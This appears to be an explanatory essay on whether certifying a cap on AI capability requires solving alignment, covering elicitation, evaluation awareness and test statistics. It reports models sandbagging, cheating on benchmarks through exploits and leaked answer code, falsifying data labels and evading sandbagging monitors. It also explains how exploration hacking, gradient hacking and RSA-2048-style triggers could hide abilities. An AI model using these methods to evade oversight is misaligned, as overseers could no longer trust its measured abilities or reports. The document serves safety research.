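# Does certifying a cap on AI capability require solving alignment anyway?

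## The claim, and what counts as alignment work

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Proposals for dealing with it fall broadly into two groups. Alignment research tries to make very capable systems behave as their designers intend, so that people could build and coexist with a superintelligence. Avoidance plans aim to keep anyone from building one, at least for some decades.

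Avoidance plans rarely ban all AI. They are usually meant to keep coding assistants, chatbots and scientific tools that are useful and not very dangerous, so they must specify which systems people may continue to build and run. One way to do this is with a capability cap, a rule that permitted systems must be unable to do certain things or must stay below a stated general level of ability. A system's certificate is the evidence and argument offered to show that it is below the cap.

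Critics argue that people who try to avoid the alignment problem by capping AI capability would face it again when they certify the cap. Certification requires showing that a system has no hidden ability above the cap. To show this, critics say, inspectors would need a way to examine the system's inner workings, a way to get honest answers from it, or grounds for trusting that its test results reflect its full ability. Alignment researchers have been working on these problems for years.

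### What a cap is, and why avoidance plans include one

A regulator might permit an assistant that writes and debugs software, summarises papers, helps a chemist plan a synthesis, and answers questions on any subject, including machine learning. Under the cap, it must be unable to carry out frontier AI research by itself. Without human guidance, it could not choose and run experiments, interpret the results and produce a model better than the best existing one, even with plenty of computing power. The cap singles out this ability because it undoes the other limits. A system that has it can supply the labour for building the superintelligence that the plan exists to prevent, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

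AI companies have drawn lines close to this one in their own safety policies. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report on how people could lose control of AI systems, gives two of them as worded in 2025. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Google DeepMind's was a system that people had already used to speed up AI development substantially beyond its historical rate. Unlike Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's threshold describes an effect rather than an ability, and nobody can confirm that effect until the acceleration is under way, which is late for a preventive rule.

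*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* addresses the same difficulty on a larger scale. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work. The lawyer objects to bans that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because such a rule cannot apply until after the harm. The post calls for precise limits on precursor abilities, such as autonomous replication and systematic deception, modeled on the fixed quantities in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. But an AI system could show less ability during an inspection than it has, while plutonium weighs the same whether or not it is being inspected.

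Several plans and research agendas contain something like a cap. Keep The Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, calls for hard global limits that would hold the general capability of AI at about human level, with the option of going further later. Its chapter on what to build instead, *Engineering the future*, allows narrow systems that beat people at one thing (such as the Go program AlphaGo), passive question-answering systems, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. For systems that act autonomously, Aguirre asks for a guarantee that limits their scope of action. He defines a guarantee as a probability for some event together with a reason to believe that number. For the research assistant, that would be a stated probability that it can do frontier research unaided, plus the grounds for that figure, which are the hard part to supply.

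*A Narrow Path*, another plan of this type, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and to build a "science and metrology of intelligence" in a later phase. Metrology is the science of measurement, so the plan would impose restrictions before mature instruments for measuring intelligence exist.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, describes a regime in which people may keep running existing systems because these are not catastrophically dangerous. If dangerous systems were built, inspectors would have to detect forbidden uses or verify that chips run only approved, non-dangerous models. According to the paper, this might be too difficult, and would be far more burdensome than never training the dangerous models. In any case, a list of approved models requires someone to show which models belong on it.

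Interest in caps extends beyond people who want a ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes "intelligence-bounded systems" among its research directions because people very often don't need state-of-the-art intelligence for their tasks, though it acknowledges that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that societies should at least have the means of restraint ready ("building the brakes") in case stronger evidence of danger arrives. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that limits the computation used in training, expresses a preference for limits based on what the trained system can do.

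### Capability, propensity and bounds

*The Loss of Control Playbook* defines a system's capabilities as the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. Its propensities are what it tends to do. An assistant that declines every request to design an AI experiment has a propensity to decline, but it may still be able to design one. A cap concerns capability because propensities are comparatively easy to change. A user can find a better prompt, or someone with a copy of the model can retrain it. *Keep The Future Human* says that others can probably remove any safety measures built into openly released models.

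Elicitation is the work of closing the gap between a model's first attempt at a task and the best it can do. Testers reword the instructions, give the model tools and more time, or train it further on the task. Under-elicitation is when the result still falls short of the model's real ability, for whatever reason. One cause is sandbagging, where the model underperforms although it could do better. In the cases of interest, it does so because it aims to look weaker than it is. Words like "aims" and "tries" are the field's shorthand and don't imply any view about machine minds. They mean that training has left the model disposed to act as if it were pursuing a goal, here by failing selectively when failure serves that goal.

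Let *s*(*e*) be a model's score on a set of research tasks when testers use elicitation method *e*. Let *E* be the set of all methods that anyone might realistically use, including whatever effort the model would make if it were pursuing the result for its own ends. The model's capability is the maximum of *s*(*e*) over *E*, and a cap at level *c* requires that maximum to be below *c*.

Each test measures *s*(*e*) for one method, which gives a lower bound on what the model can do. A certificate needs an upper bound, which requires a reason to believe that no method in *E* would reach *c*. If the assistant completes 12 of 20 research tasks, it can do at least 12, but the claim that it cannot do 13 also covers all the methods the testers did not try. *E* also needs a limit, because enough further training may give a model an ability it lacked rather than draw out one it already had. People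 can disagree about where that limit lies, and so about whether a given model "has" the ability at all.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for justifying the claim that an AI system is safe, calls this kind of certificate an inability argument. Developers claim that their systems are "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting". Because the claim covers any realistic setting, it requires an upper bound on what the system can do. Inability is one of four categories in the framework, alongside control, trustworthiness and deference. It appeals to someone writing an avoidance plan because, on its face, it requires no claim about what the system values, since a system that cannot do frontier research cannot do it whatever its values are.

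### The argument in premises

The critics' complaint comes out as follows, with *C* standing for the forbidden ability.

1. An avoidance plan that permits some AI systems needs assurance that those systems lack *C*.
2. A system may have *C* without showing it.
3. Ruling this out needs insight into the system's internals, or truthful reports of what it knows, or confidence that it is trying when people test it.
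4. Each of these is unsolved alignment research.
5. So the plan depends on solving alignment, or at least some of it.

The argument combines claims from several authors, not all of whom were writing about caps. The need for assurance comes from the plans themselves. The three routes correspond to existing research on interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and does; on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer; and on sandbagging.

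Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, contains an early statement of the claim that behaviour is not enough. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was writing about the difficulty of alignment in general, not about a treaty. In item 31, he argues that a strategically aware intelligence can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people watching it, so "you can't rely on behavioral inspection to determine facts about an AI" that it might want to deceive you about. His two examples are how smart the AI is and whether it has acquired strategic awareness.

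A certificate is about how smart a system is, which is one of Item 31's examples of what behaviour cannot settle. The other example, strategic awareness, matters as much. Item 31 applies only to systems with strategic awareness and a possible motive to deceive. Because behaviour cannot settle whether a system has that awareness, a preliminary test for it would need its own certificate before a negative result could justify trusting the other tests.

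Item 31 rules out one kind of evidence but does not by itself establish that the other kinds cannot be obtained. Other items give some support for that further claim. In item 25 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea what was going on inside large models. In item 27 he warned that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. Both judgements date from 2022 and bear on the fourth premise only as far as they still hold.

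A defender of caps could object in several ways. A plan might limit something other than capability, such as training compute, and so never require a measurement of *C*. The list of three routes might be incomplete, since some systems may be too weak to deceive anybody. Where people can recognise success, training might bring out the capability whatever the model's aims, unless the model avoids succeeding during training (exploration hacking) or steers the changes that training makes to it (gradient hacking). And a problem unsolved for superintelligence may be manageable for a roughly human-level assistant.

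### Three strengths of the conclusion

Much also depends on the word "alignment" in the last line. People use it for targets of very different difficulty, and the conclusion changes with the target. Certification might need:

- (a) a system with values that are safe at any level of power;
- (b) tools that alignment researchers are trying to build, such as a reliable way of reading a model's internals or of getting truthful answers from it;
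- (c) only a model that does its best on the tasks people set it.

If certification requires values that stay safe at any level of power, an avoidance plan with a cap is close to pointless, because anyone able to certify the modest assistant could have built a safe superintelligence. If it requires the researchers' tools, some alignment research has to be done first, and the interesting question is how much. If best effort on set tasks is enough, the plan requires only that systems near the cap try their best during tests.

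The definitions in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) show how far apart certifying a cap and solving alignment are. Carlsmith is concerned with loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and become the dominant actors on the planet. He distinguishes between ways of preventing this. People avoid the problem if nobody builds superintelligent agents at all. They handle it if they build the agents and stay safe, but cannot safely use the agents' main beneficial capabilities, perhaps because they can trust them only with mathematics, or only in a very restrictive environment. They solve it if they build the agents, stay safe, have the main benefits of superintelligence within reach, and can safely elicit the agents' main beneficial capabilities.

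Avoidance plans aim to avoid the problem in this sense. Carlsmith says that the world is avoiding it now, though perhaps not for much longer, and that avoiding it need not mean giving up the benefits. People might get many of those benefits from AI that does not act as an agent, from agents with uneven abilities, or from fast agents only somewhat better than humans. A cap would have to allow systems like these, but the somewhat-better-than-human agents would already exceed the limit that Keep The Future Human proposes.

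Carlsmith's standard for solving the problem deliberately requires little of an AI's values. He uses "elicitation" to mean the result one gets when an AI tries its hardest to do a task in the desired way, whereas testers usually mean the methods for obtaining that result. He leaves open what role the AI's motivations play in producing the result. He distinguishes his standard from complete alignment, the much stronger target in (a), which requires superintelligent systems to fully share the values people would endorse in the limit of reflection.

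The case for demanding complete alignment is that a superintelligence would be too powerful for outside constraints or inner inhibitions to contain, and would prevent people from correcting it or shutting it down. It would then optimise without limit for whatever long-term goals it had, and unless those goals were exactly right, the future would lose nearly all its value. Carlsmith takes none of these steps for granted, even for superintelligence. Yudkowsky takes the picture more seriously, but he also distinguishes a system that wants exactly what people would want on reflection from one that merely accepts correction. In item 24 of *AGI ruin*, he considers the first out of reach for a first attempt and the second unworkable too, though less so.

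Getting a model's best effort on a test requires much less than any of this. It involves only the elicitation component of Carlsmith's definition. The system need not be superintelligent, the tasks are just those in the test, and the result doesn't show how the system would behave if it had real power. A model with bad values could meet the requirement if training made it perform. Admirable values wouldn't ensure certification, since a model that had them could still fail because it can do frontier research. Good values would help the inspector only indirectly, because such a model would presumably answer honestly when asked what it can do.

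Even so, (c) is still part of alignment. Carlsmith's list of loss-of-control behaviours includes intentionally misrepresenting safety-relevant facts, including facts about capabilities. Deliberate sandbagging is therefore an alignment failure on his account, and preventing it is alignment work, though only for a single behaviour.

The boundary between (b) and (c) is less firm than the one around (a). The people who sign a certificate need grounds for believing that the model did its best. If the only good grounds come from reading the model's internals or from a reliable way of getting the truth out of it, then even the modest requirement can't be met without the researchers' tools. How hard it is to meet depends again on the system. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith's earlier treatment, suggests that an "honest question-answerer", with the ability to make an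 AI's behaviour depend on the answers, is probably enough to solve the problem for superintelligence without giving the AI any concern for humanity's values on reflection. An inspector would need honest answers only about the system's own abilities, and that system may be far weaker than a superintelligence.

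## What a failed test shows about a model's abilities

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, which limits how well testing, the obvious method, can certify a cap. If a model finds a flaw in a program during a test, we know it can find that flaw, but a model that misses the flaw might have found it with other instructions, better tools or more effort.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

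In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. Both are researchers at MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty that prefers limits on capability. They don't expect more thorough testing of the same kind to help, because they think testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out a model's best performance. A model that fails a test may later succeed if someone trains it a little further, gives it better tools or finds a new way to interact with it.

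Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and its ability to exploit buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, the model at first exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.

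The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. A certificate that places a model just under the cap with today's tools could therefore prove wrong even if nobody retrains the model.

Testing each part of a forbidden ability separately doesn't remove the difficulty, because models can learn in context. They can pick up a skill from material in the prompt, or from their own earlier work on a task, without further training. An AI research assistant might be good at writing experiment code and reading results but poor at choosing experiments. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers would struggle to predict whether such a system could acquire the missing skill as it worked. Even a system that narrowly fails every component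 test might learn enough this way to gain the forbidden ability.

They also doubt that tests on today's models can warn of dangerous abilities in later ones. Company safety policies often rely on precursor abilities, weaker skills that are supposed to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the gap between them is wide enough for testers to notice the weaker skills first. The gap could be narrower than expected, or a single improvement could produce both abilities at once. The timing of certification therefore matters for a cap. If inspectors test only finished models, they will discover that a system is over the limit only after the developer has trained it and perhaps used it internally.

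Testers also have to know what to test for. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model trained partly on genomic data that identifies biological threats people have missed. This is less of a problem for a cap on a named ability, such as frontier AI research, than for a general promise of safety, but the system might still do such research in a way the test designers hadn't thought of.

### How much 300 failures establish

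A failed test is evidence that a model lacks an ability, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely a model with the ability is to fail. Call that probability *q*, and suppose that a model without the ability always fails. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by *q*. If testers begin with even odds, a failure lowers them to 1 to 20 when *q* is 0.05 but barely changes them when *q* is 0.95. Much of the dispute over inability arguments is about whether anyone knows *q*.

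Repeated tests lower *q*, as long as the tries are independent. Suppose a model fails all 300 tasks it attempts, and let *p* be its chance of success on each. The probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.99%. If *p* were higher, the testers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one success, so they can report with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 1%. For other numbers of tries, if all fail, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries.

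Even a 1% success rate may be enough to breach a cap. At that rate, a system has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. If success is easy to recognise, an owner with enough chips can run the attempts in parallel and keep one that worked.

Small samples also miss rare events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task, which the outside testers Apollo Research used to look for sabotage. At that rate, 300 runs would have shown no falsification about 60% of the time, and testers would have needed roughly 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This task tested conduct, but the same arithmetic applies to tests of ability.

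The calculation assumes that future tasks come from the same pool as the test tasks, and a certificate would have to defend that assumption separately. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a model correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions, testers can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from the set, but real tasks don't come from that set. Likewise, 300 failures on short, fixed research exercises are weak evidence that a model would fail at a project lasting months.

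The attempts also aren't independent if something affects all of them. Every early run of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows used the same limited tooling. A thousand more runs would have measured the success rate with that tooling more precisely, but the result would still have been about 5%.

Failures are evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was also trying. Let *a* be its success rate when it tries, and *t* the fraction of test runs in which it tries. Testers observe only *a* × *t*, and 300 failures show that it is below about 1%. If the model always tries, *a* is also below about 1%. If it tries in a tenth of the runs, *a* could be as high as 10%, and if it tries in fewer than one run in a hundred, the failures put no limit on *a*. More runs help only if *t* is known to be above zero, and testers can't learn *t* from the runs.

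### Human attackers and systems acting on their own

Barnett and Thiergart think the lack of an upper bound is less serious when the danger comes from people misusing a model. Testers then need only be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, and don't have to know everything the model could do. If skilled testers with more access and more time cannot get a model to help with an attack, less skilled attackers probably can't either.

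Testers can in principle secure that advantage by working with a version of the model that has no safety training, or by training it specifically on the dangerous task, while attackers have only the public product. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to the skill, expertise and computing resources of different malicious actors. The advantage disappears if the developer releases the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or someone steals them. Testers also may not match a hostile state, and they can't easily measure the gap because information about state capabilities is classified. Barnett and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that evaluations did not yet meet the standard even for misuse.

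Testing must meet a higher standard when a system acts on its own. Such a system might use its abilities more fully than any human tester can elicit them, so it is no longer enough for testers to do better than human attackers. Certifying a cap requires meeting this higher standard, because the definition of capability given earlier includes whatever effort the model would make for its own ends.

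A cap on AI research is hard to certify even when the only concern is misuse. The party most likely to break the cap is the model's own developer, which has the weights, the chips and the staff who know the model best. Inspectors would have to be better at elicitation than the developer, or require the developer to do its best elicitation for them and have some way to check that it did.

### Poor testing and deliberate failure

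Ordinary under-elicitation is an engineering problem. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a small example in *EvalDetectBench*, where they measured how well models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of real use. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A fixed set of questions, which earlier researchers had chosen for one model, understated other models' scores by up to 0.08. The team corrected this by choosing the questions separately for each model.

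With more staff, time and money, testers can reduce problems of this sort and see the gap between the model's measured and actual abilities narrow. If each of ten successive improvements to the tools raises the model's score by less than the one before, testers have some reason to think the score is near the limit of what the model can do.

If a model is sandbagging, scores that level off are no longer a reason to think it has reached its limit, because a model that aims to stay under a cap can produce that pattern at whatever score it chooses. A bad prompt doesn't lower scores more when the test matters more, but a sandbagging model fails on exactly the tests where success would count against it. How far its score falls below its ability then depends on its goals, which better testing tools won't establish.

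To sandbag selectively, a model must recognise a test, or at least a task relevant to the cap, be disposed to underperform on it, and be able to fail convincingly. Later experiments with deliberately trained models are relevant to the third condition. For ordinary frontier models, there are more figures on recognition than on the other two conditions.

### How often models recognise a test

How often models explicitly recognised that they were being tested varied widely in 2025, both between models and between tests. Li and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs when Apollo Research tested it for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that its developers didn't intend. That September, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, found much lower rates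 in the written reasoning of two OpenAI models. o4-mini reasoned about being under evaluation in 0.9% of samples, which rose to 5.5% after training designed to reduce covert misbehaviour. For o3, the rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The rate rose more in an experimental OpenAI model, from 2.0% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one, during capability training that included no safety training.

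OpenAI's 2026 models showed much higher rates. OpenAI reports that when Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate rose to 50.6% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model expressed awareness so often and testing time was so limited.

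The rate varies a good deal with the material. In simulations that OpenAI built from its employees' real coding tasks, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. More realistic tests therefore help, although Astra still noticed more often than Sol on the same tasks.

The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also the first model OpenAI released externally with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the area a cap on AI research would govern. If that pattern holds, models will get better at noticing tests as they approach the cap.

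Written reasoning probably understates how often models recognise tests, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues instead asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or from real use, and found AUROC scores between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each company's family, the newest model scored highest. These scores are also lower bounds, because the method relies on honest answers and a model that hid its ability to recognise tests would score lower.

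A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a certificate only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Apollo Research found in controlled comparisons that o3 took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and these figures cover a single environment.

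Other work finds weaker effects. Anthropic described the effects of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Opus 4.8 as "only modest". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they mention a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities. A high rate of test awareness is therefore a poor guide to how inaccurate a score is.

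Anthropic's later figures try to count only test awareness that affects what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model rated evidence from Mythos's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice Mythos made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the card gives little information on whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

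A model that suspects it is being tested can do worse than it does in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) summarises a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real use. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, yet they did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Much seemed to depend on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

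A capability test could go wrong in the same way. A model might mistake a hard research problem for a test of restraint, hold back, and score below its ability without trying to look weak. Clearer instructions might fix this, if testers realised what had happened.

Most of these figures come from tests of conduct, where a model that knows it is being tested may look better behaved than it is. There is less direct evidence that frontier models deliberately lower their scores on capability tests (sandbagging). Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a running list of its assessments, reports that a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed in 2025 and that GPT-5.4 sandbagged at low rates in March 2026. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect sandbagging. Because Astra was following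 an instruction, this doesn't show how often it sandbags unprompted. But it does mean that a lack of alerts from those monitors is weak evidence that a model like Astra was trying to do well.

### One model, three time horizons

A model's behavior can distort its capability score even when it isn't deliberately underperforming. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it included exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

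METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data left. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

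Suppose a regulator had set a cap at 50 hours. Sol would pass under the first scoring rule, with the whole interval below the limit, but would exceed the limit on the point estimates from the other two. The rules differ in what they assume about runs where the model took a shortcut. Counting such a run as a failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, when the run shows only that it didn't. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it bypassed, although finding the shortcut may also be an ability that a regulator should worry about.

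METR nevertheless concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, which is the kind of conclusion a certificate would need to state. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The evidence for an upper limit therefore came largely from outside METR's own test, some of it supplied by the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

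Other models cheat as well. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench benchmark that range from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A time horizon would be easier to calculate if models showed less cheating. But METR writes that if future models showed far fewer faults of this kind, it might worry more that they had learned to evade detection. It adds that a traditional test before release cannot rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

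### Estimating the gap from heavily trained tasks

People who think testing can support a cap can reply that developers now train models intensively by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks such as coding where success is easy to check. Developers also have strong commercial reasons to get the best performance they can on those tasks. On such tasks, test results are probably close to a model's real ability, at least when the tests allow about as much computation per task as the training did.

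The concern is then messier work, such as running a research project, where success is harder to score and models have had less practice. An inspector can make the pessimistic assumption that, with better elicitation, the model could do this work about as well as the work it has trained on most. If it reliably completes coding tasks that take people a day, the inspector treats it as able to complete research tasks that take people a day. Large amounts of extra computation might improve performance further, but an inspector can use existing methods to estimate how quickly the returns diminish. One rough guess is that heavy spending might give a model the abilities of models from six to twelve months later, at a much higher cost per task. The inspector could add that gain as a margin.

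Barnett and Thiergart partly allowed for this argument in 2024, when they suggested that capabilities might become easier to elicit from systems trained directly to act as agents, though they considered this very uncertain. The argument also shifts the question from proof to estimation. Nobody can prove that no future method will get more out of a model, but an inspector might still forecast a range for what a well-funded team could get out of it within, say, four years, and refuse the certificate if the top of that range exceeds the cap. That would be enough for Aguirre's guarantee, which requires only a probability and a reason to believe it.

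The size of the margin is hard to justify, though. Skills don't transfer evenly between tasks, and a model could be unusually strong in an area that no developer has trained or tested. New scaffolding alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%. An estimate based on past gaps won't account for a new elicitation method that works much better than the old ones.

The pessimistic assumption also makes it harder for the avoidance plan to permit useful systems. A regulator would like to permit an assistant that is very good at writing and debugging software. If the regulator uses coding ability to estimate research ability, the assistant may fail the test because of the skill that makes it useful, even if it could never run a research programme. The regulator would then have to forbid it or accept a less cautious estimate.

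The measure can also depend on how the model behaves. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol came from software tasks, where the gap should be smallest according to the reply. The estimate assumes that training brought out the model's full effort on those tasks. That assumption is reasonable for a model that cannot resist its training, but it needs a separate argument for a model that might.

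## Whether capability is easier to verify than values

Defenders of caps also appeal to training in their main reply to the critics. If inspectors suspect that a model is holding back, they can train it by rewarding success until it succeeds or further training stops helping. Nobody has a comparable tool for finding out what a model values. On this view, certifying a cap is much easier than alignment, even though a model might try to hide either its capabilities or its values.

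### What training can reveal

To find out whether a model can break into a certain kind of computer, inspectors can set one up, tell the model to break in, and watch. They don't need to know how to do it themselves, as long as they can recognise success. If the model fails, they can train it on similar computers and test it again. A failure after training is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure before it, because training searches for slightly altered versions of the model that succeed.

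It is much harder to find out whether the model would take over a data centre if it had a real opportunity. Inspectors can simulate one, but a model that behaves well in the simulation may have good values or may have noticed that the data centre is fake. Training the model on such scenarios doesn't resolve this ambiguity. If it learns to behave well in them, inspectors know that it can, which they had little reason to doubt, and the training may have changed the disposition they wanted to measure.

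A model's capability is defined as what elicitation methods can get it to do, and training is one of those methods, so any score reached through training counts as evidence of capability. A claim about values concerns what the model does without the pressure of training, in situations that may not arise until it has real power.

In July 2023, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger used an example from Paul Christiano to show how hard those situations can be to stage. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number whose two prime factors nobody has publicly identified. A computer can check a proposed pair of factors almost instantly, so a model could behave well until it saw the right pair, and testers would have no way to show it one. Hubinger claims that, in general, recognising such evidence is easier than forging it, so a cautious enough model should be better at spotting tests than testers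 are at disguising them.

One reader doubted that this holds in general, because for many problems checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. An extremely cautious model may also wait forever if it requires proof that nobody can forge, but if it accepts weaker evidence, testers may be able to fake that evidence.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the problem and argues that no finite set of observations of a model's behaviour is enough to identify its underlying alignment if the model can recognise tests. Adding observations doesn't generally help if the model can still tell that it is being tested. Plain capability tests have the same weakness, as the case of the 300 failures showed, but capability testers can also train the model.

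Guaranteeing good values, like certifying a cap, does require establishing a negative, in this case that no realistic situation leads the model to do something terrible. Inspectors can't search every situation, just as they can't try every elicitation method. Inspectors of a cap have an advantage because they can create the situations they care about and use each partial success to guide the search.

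### Four kinds of evaluation

Hubinger sorted evaluations by what testers must assume about the model before they can trust the result. The simplest kind is plain testing, where testers give the model tasks without training it on them. They must assume that it isn't gaming the test, and more tests of the same kind can't justify that assumption. Hubinger thought the justification would usually have to be that the model lacks situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what is happening to it. He advised against building regulation on such tests. OpenAI's 2026 models often recognize when they are being tested, so it is hard to argue today that a model lacks this awareness.

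Testers can also train the model on a task by reinforcement learning and then measure how well it does. This suits tasks that they can score but can't demonstrate. Hubinger's example is a model that might be able to rent cloud servers and train other AI models on them. If the model could do this but was failing on purpose, the rewards should train the failure away. This doesn't work if the model is exploration hacking, which means it never takes the successful action, so there is nothing to reward. Testers who use this method must assume that exploration hacking isn't happening.

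A third option, supervised fine-tuning, needs worked examples of the task. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's output matches the examples, and testers then try the model on other problems drawn at random from the same pool. The examples contain the successful actions, so the model can't keep them out of its training data. To hide a capability, it would have to interfere with the effect of the training, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger considered this so difficult that he expected such evaluations to be trustworthy until models were well into the superhuman range.

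Hubinger's last kind is understanding-based evaluation, which tests how well the developers understand their model, for instance from its internal computations. He listed a key assumption for each of the other kinds but put question marks for this one. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to measure that understanding reliably.

In his view, none of the behavioural evaluations can establish alignment. Plain tests examine what a model does by default, but a model can game them to look aligned. Evaluations that involve training avoid much of this gaming because they measure what a model can do. If testers train a model to design a weapon and it succeeds, they have learned that it can design one, which is the information a cap requires. They have learned very little about its values, because the result is weak evidence of whether it would have designed a weapon unprompted.

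Hubinger added that good alignment evaluations weren't urgent, because most models of 2023 couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they were misaligned. Until that changed, testers could judge safety mainly by capability. An avoidance plan with a cap is an attempt to keep models that limited. If the cap is low enough that permitted models can't do serious harm whatever their values, nobody has to verify the values. But if a cap forbids autonomous frontier research and still allows excellent hacking, inspectors would have to verify values even if every certificate were correct.

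### Why gradient hacking looks difficult

During training, gradient descent calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the model's error, holding the other weights fixed, and then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Hubinger's original idea for how a model might exploit this is that the model checks its own objective and fails badly on the task whenever it detects a change. Small changes to the objective then raise the error, so gradient descent avoids them. Gradient descent could remove the check instead, but the check adds no error while the objective stays intact, so removing it wouldn't reduce the error.

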